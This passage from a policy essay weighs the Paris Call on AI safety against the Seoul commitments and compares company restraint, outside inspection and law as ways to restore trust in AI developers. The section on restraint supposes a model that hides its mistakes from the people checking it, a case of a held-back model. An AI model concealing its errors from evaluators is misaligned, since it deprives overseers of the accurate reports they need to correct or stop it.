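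Other parts of the text improve on the Seoul commitments. The developers promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which might have helped OpenAI's former staff in 2024. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format so outsiders could compare them.

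But the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. In Seoul, companies had at least promised to set their own limits by a fixed date. The published versions also differ on the areas of consensus. The Élysée and Dutch texts list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text omits the word. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

The governments accepted new promises, but they seem not to have fully trusted the companies. Canada and Finland had signed an appeal for compulsory testing only seven weeks earlier. The Paris text credits the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork for cooperation and mentions no breaches, which could suggest trust. But it also says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and it asks for oversight by national authorities, which governments would have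 had little reason to do if they fully trusted the companies.

A lack of alternatives explains some signatures better than others. Norway and Bahrain have little power over a company in San Francisco. France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the European Union, which already has legal powers over AI companies under its AI Act. They could accept weak promises at little risk because they gave up none of those powers by signing. The Paris Call shows mainly that the signatories still found the companies worth negotiating with. It would be good evidence of trust if a government had postponed a law or cancelled an inspection in return, but the text includes no request for either.

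### Restraint, inspection and law

Suppose a company finds during testing that its new model often hides its mistakes from the people checking it. The company might choose to hold the model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the quickest remedy because it needs nobody else's consent, but it relies entirely on the company. If managers release the model anyway and leave the problem out of the system card, governments may never find out about it.

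Outside inspectors could find the problem even if managers wanted to hide it. Amodei has proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, which would let them see much more than a tester who receives a finished model. Their value would depend on who appoints them and what they may publish. Anthropic has already redacted METR's findings, and British testers have gone without early access to a model. Inspectors who cannot stop a release also need someone else to act on their findings.

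A law can give inspectors a right of entry, require the company to publish the inspectors' findings and forbid a model's release. It can also hold a company to a promise that has become expensive to keep, which is when voluntary promises are least reliable. California's SB 53 does part of this, but lets companies write the frameworks they must follow. With such laws, people can rely on a company without believing in its good character, just as a customer can rely on a bank she dislikes if she knows that regulators will punish it for cheating her.

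For a foreign government, American law solves only part of the problem. A British minister would have to believe that Washington would enforce the law fairly and share the results, and the June export ban gave him reasons to doubt both. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* proposes an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help set common red lines and check compliance. It would reassure the minister more than an American agency could, but only if the United States and China agreed to admit its inspectors.

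Law and inspection together would therefore restore more trust than restraint alone. Restraint still matters in the meantime, because it helps others judge which companies would probably behave well when nobody is watching. Andrew King, who has studied self-regulation in several industries, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that it can work only if outsiders reward effective programmes and punish ineffective ones. Governments could start to do this through the contracts they award. A company that shelves an unsafe model has less reason to do so again if a competitor that releases one is treated just as well.
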